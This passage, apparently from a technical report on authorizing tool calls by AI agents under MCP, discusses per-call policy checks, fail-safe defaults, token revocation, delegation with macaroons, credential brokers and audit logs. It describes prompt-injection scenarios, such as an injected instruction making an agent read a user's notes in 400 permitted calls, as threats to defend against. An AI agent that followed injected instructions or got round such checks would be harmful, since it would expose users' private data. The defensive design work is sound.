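Grants limited by action and resource may still be too coarse. An attacker can have the agent use the right tool with the wrong arguments, which a check on the tool's name won't catch. *ToolFence* compared grants of increasing detail on 285 proposed calls. Tying the grant to a tool stopped only the 31 calls in which the attack had substituted a different tool. The set apparently included legitimate calls, so the other 254 were not all successful attacks. The finer grants in *ToolFence* also limit the stage of the task at which the agent may use a tool and how many times.

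### Does each call need its own decision?

Commentators disagree about how far the stronger OAuth rules in the July 2026 version of MCP provide complete mediation. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, argues that MCP applies established OAuth principles to agents and needs no fundamentally new way of managing identity and access. In Tabata's view, companies can keep handling issuers, client credentials and long-running access as they have for years.

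*MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* argues that OAuth is necessary but leaves the main question open. A valid token may permit tool calls in general, but somebody still has to decide whether this caller may run `delete_customer` on this data now. The post proposes this sequence for each call:

1. A gateway checks the token and reads the tool's name from the `Mcp-Name` header.
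2. It sends the user, the tool and details of the arguments to a separate program, a policy decision point.
3. That program answers yes, no, or yes on a condition such as a manager's approval.
4. The gateway forwards the call only if the answer allows it.

The post's writer is the chief executive of Permit.io, which sells such a program. WorkOS makes a similar argument, using the example of an agent that deletes a production database under a permission the user granted three hours earlier. Both companies have an interest in the conclusion.

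People who don't sell these products also recommend authorizing each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources, excluding vendors' marketing, and concluded that systems should do this instead of relying on broad trust given at the start. The conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it matches the one drawn from the 1975 principles. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security page also lists, among common mistakes, treating the scopes in a token as sufficient without authorization logic on the server. The US National Security Agency, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, has noted that MCP can't exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, so each server has to bring its own rules.

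Tabata and Permit.io disagree less than their argument suggests. Tabata doesn't claim that a token is enough to authorize every call, and Permit.io keeps OAuth for identity and consent. The main dispute is whether a separate product should decide each call. The paired experiment gives little support for using one, because Open Policy Agent blocked the same requests as ordinary code that read the permissions in the token. A company with fifty MCP servers may still prefer a separate product so that it can keep one set of rules instead of fifty.

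The separate program, Open Policy Agent, also took longer: the median request took 14 to 24 milliseconds, compared with about 2 milliseconds with the broad or narrow token. Hagverdiyev warns against ranking the methods by these local timings, but even the longest is short compared with the time a model usually needs to write its next call.

Where the check runs matters more than the few milliseconds it takes. A gateway in front of the notes server can check a request for a note from Dana's agent, but not the notes server's own request to the storage service. According to Stack Overflow's guide, MCP doesn't specify how a server authorizes its own requests to the services behind it. The check also has to read the arguments, because the tool name `read_note` is the same for a shopping list and for salary notes. It has to confirm that the header matches the body as well.

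Even a perfect check on each call can miss the combined effect of many calls. An injected instruction could make the agent read Dana's notes one at a time, in 400 permitted calls in a row. Surapani and colleagues name cumulative limits and enforcement at the moment of the call as the two main unsolved problems. A budget like the one in *ToolFence* would slow the copying, but Dana's real work sometimes needs hundreds of reads too.

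### When no rule applies

With fail-safe defaults, a system denies access when its rules don't mention a case or the checking program crashes. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a system should list what it allows rather than what it forbids, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks someone who then complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in, and nobody may notice.

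Wildcard scopes such as `notes:*` break this principle. If the notes company adds a `share_note` tool next month, every agent with the wildcard can use it immediately, although Dana approved the permission before the tool existed. The company can cause the same problem by quietly widening what `notes:write` allows.

ScopeGate, a program by Mellafe Zuvic, refuses a call unless four checks succeed: the scope, the caller's authorization, the limits on money, and whether the same operation has already run. No language model takes part in the decision. If the payments service goes down and ScopeGate can't tell whether a transfer has already gone through, Dana's agent has to wait. That is annoying but probably right for a payment, though it might be needlessly strict for a search of her notes.

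### A key the agent doesn't have

Saltzer and Schroeder trace separation of privilege to an observation Roger Needham made in 1973. If a lock needs two keys, different people or programs can hold them, so no single deception is enough to open it.

The notes company could require both the token and Dana's confirmation on its own web page, which names the notes her agent is about to delete. A confirmation box inside the agent application is weaker, because a malicious program on her laptop might supply both the token and the click.

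WorkOS points out that MCP's "step-up" procedure isn't designed to establish that a person is present. It asks for a wider scope, so nothing happens if the token already has that scope. A notes server could instead send the user to a web page during a tool call to confirm the action, but each company would have to design its own confirmation. The server should do this only for actions that are hard to undo, to avoid adding to consent fatigue.

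### Cancelling a token

A copied capability is hard to revoke unless the copy points to something the owner still controls, as with Redell's forwarder. Saltzer and Schroeder state this as a rule that revocation requires indirection. An access list provides that indirection because the system checks it on every access, so removing a user's name blocks that user's next attempt.

Tokens come in both forms. A signed token with readable claims is like a capability copied without a forwarder, since the notes server can check it alone and won't learn that Dana has cancelled it. A token that the server looks up with the authorization server on each use is like an entry on the list. At forty calls a minute, the choice for Dana's agent looks like this:

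| How the notes server checks | Requests to the authorization server per hour | Longest time a cancelled token still works |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only, one-hour token | 1, to refresh | 60 minutes |
| Signature only, five-minute token | 12, to refresh | 5 minutes |
| Looks the token up and remembers the answer for a minute | About 60 | 1 minute |
| Looks the token up on every call | About 2,400 | Until the next call |

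Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about remembered answers, and the third row shows why, though a one-minute delay may be acceptable if it means forty times fewer requests. Looking up the token on every call also means that a notes server with fail-safe defaults must refuse everybody if the authorization server goes down. A company can combine the methods, checking signatures for reads and looking the token up before a deletion.

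Cancelling an agent's task can itself do damage. An agent that is moving notes between folders may stop with some notes in each. Letting it finish is no better if the user is cancelling because it is doing the wrong thing.

Disconnecting her agent at the notes company doesn't cancel the storage token that the company holds for her. If she distrusts the company as well as the agent, she also has to cancel that token at the storage service. Nobody appears to have measured how long cancelled tokens keep working at real MCP servers.

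### Passing on less than one holds

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. If Dana's agent asks a separate summarizing agent to read the March budget note and passes on its own token, the summarizing agent can read all 400 notes. *CAPMAS* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a signed JSON Web Token can't be changed after issue, so its holder can pass on only the whole token or nothing.

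In token exchange, the holder of a token asks the authorization server for a narrower one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends this where one organization manages all the agents. For looser networks, it suggests tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

Arnar Birgisson and colleagues published the best-known design, macaroons, in 2014. A macaroon carries a list of conditions and a code that protects them. The code comes from HMAC, a function that mixes a secret key with a text and can't feasibly be run backwards. The notes server has a secret *K* and gives Dana's agent the first text and *s*₀. The agent adds three conditions:

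```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "notes of user-4471")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "note = budget-march")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "before 09:20")
```

It sends the helper all four texts but only the last code, *s*₃. The helper can add a fifth line in the same way. It can't remove the time limit, because it would need *s*₂, which it can't compute from *s*₃. When the helper calls, the notes server recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with *s*₃, and checks that every condition holds.

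This comes close to "this file, for this task", and it takes little computation. However, a server needs *K* to check a macaroon, and anyone with *K* can also make one. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, therefore recommends macaroons only where every checking service is trusted. The notes company and the storage service would not share such a key. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes Biscuit tokens, which use public-key signatures so that a service can check a token without being able to issue one. *CAPMAS* rejects Biscuit tokens for its own purposes because they are larger and slower to process.

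Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so a stolen copy works until 09:20. Dana's agent still holds the wide token. Narrowing protects her from a careless or dishonest helper, but a prompt injection can mislead her own agent into using the wide token or writing looser conditions. Somebody must also choose the conditions. *CAPMAS* trains a model to infer them from the user's request, so the chain's security depends partly on that model's accuracy.

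*AgentCap* (2026) puts the rules for delegation outside the agents. Each agent signs what it passes on, and a separate rule must allow its type of agent to delegate to the recipient's type, up to a maximum depth. The system treats a request for wider permissions as malformed. Before each use, it checks every link back to the original grant, including whether somebody has revoked it, rather than relying on an earlier check. This follows the 1975 advice closely, but each added agent requires more checking.

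*AIP* notes that the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) supports token exchange, which lets a caller send a narrowed token but doesn't by itself require one. The `act` claim in an exchanged token can identify the acting party, though an authorization server may leave it out, so *AIP* goes too far in claiming that token exchange leaves no record of the chain. How much harm is prevented by narrowing tokens among agents in ordinary use is still an open question.

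### When the employer decides

If Dana uses the notes service for work, her employer may want to choose which agents can connect. MCP's enterprise-managed authorization does this through the identity provider, the service where employees sign in each morning. It rests on an IETF draft for connections between applications, which the identity provider otherwise never sees. Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, the documentation of a software library, sets out the exchange, which works like this for Dana:

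1. Dana signs in to her employer's identity provider, and the MCP client receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The client sends the statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the notes server.
3. If the employer's policy allows it, the provider signs a short-lived grant for this user, this client and this server.
4. The client takes the grant to the notes company's authorization server and receives an access token.

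Dana sees no consent page, so an attacker can't trick her into approving one, but she also has no chance to refuse. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that asking each employee for consent is the wrong model for a company's data, which seems right. But for private accounts, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes individual consent as ideal. The extension has been stable since June 18, 2026, according to MCP.Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026), while the draft it builds on is not yet a finished standard.

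The same draft might help with the second hop. The notes company and the storage service have no reason to trust each other's tokens, but both may trust a shared customer's identity provider. The provider could then approve the connection between them without a browser sign-in.

This arrangement controls who may connect and can limit scopes, but it doesn't check individual calls. When Dana leaves the company, the identity provider can refuse new grants immediately. An access token issued that morning still works until it expires, unless the notes server checks whether it has been revoked, and a refresh token from the notes company could remain valid after she leaves.

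### Keeping secrets away from the model

A credential broker is a program that holds secrets and adds them to requests after the model has written the requests. The model's output for `read_note` contains the note's name but not the key. The broker checks that the request is going to the right address, attaches the credential, sends the request and returns only the reply. MCP clients already handle tokens from a browser sign-in in roughly this way. A broker does the same for the API keys that users would otherwise paste into chats and configuration files, so a prompt injection that makes the model repeat its whole conversation doesn't reveal them. If the local notes server also sends its requests through the broker, a malicious package can't read a key from its environment.

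A broker prevents credential theft but not misuse. In the paired experiment, the models produced only an action, a resource and some arguments, and the test's own code supplied the credentials. With the broad token, 1,649 harmful requests still went through. The broker is also a new deputy that can be confused. If it attaches Dana's storage key to any request that arrives on her laptop, another program there can use the key without seeing it. The broker therefore needs to identify its caller and apply the same limits as any other server. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many thefts brokers prevent.

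### Records

Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss a weaker principle, compromise recording. They compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but only by leaving damage that the owner will find. They doubt that the principle suits computers, because a clever attacker can erase the traces.

A useful record of an agent's call would include the user, the agent, any agents in between, the tool and its arguments, and the authorization decision. The record should identify the token without containing it, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the record. The Model Context Protocol security page recommends logging each request for wider scopes and what the authorization server granted, with an identifier that links the entries. It adds that a single all-purpose scope hides what the user meant to permit, so narrow scopes also make better records.

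Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented systems reliably meet all three requirements. Tracing is the hard part with a prompt injection. The notes server's log will correctly record that Dana's agent read her salary notes with her token, but not that the instruction came from a paragraph in a shared document. To show that, the agent application would have to record which text the model had read before each call, and preferably where each argument came from, as CaMeL's labels do. Such a record would contain much of Dana's private reading, so the company keeping it would have to protect it too.
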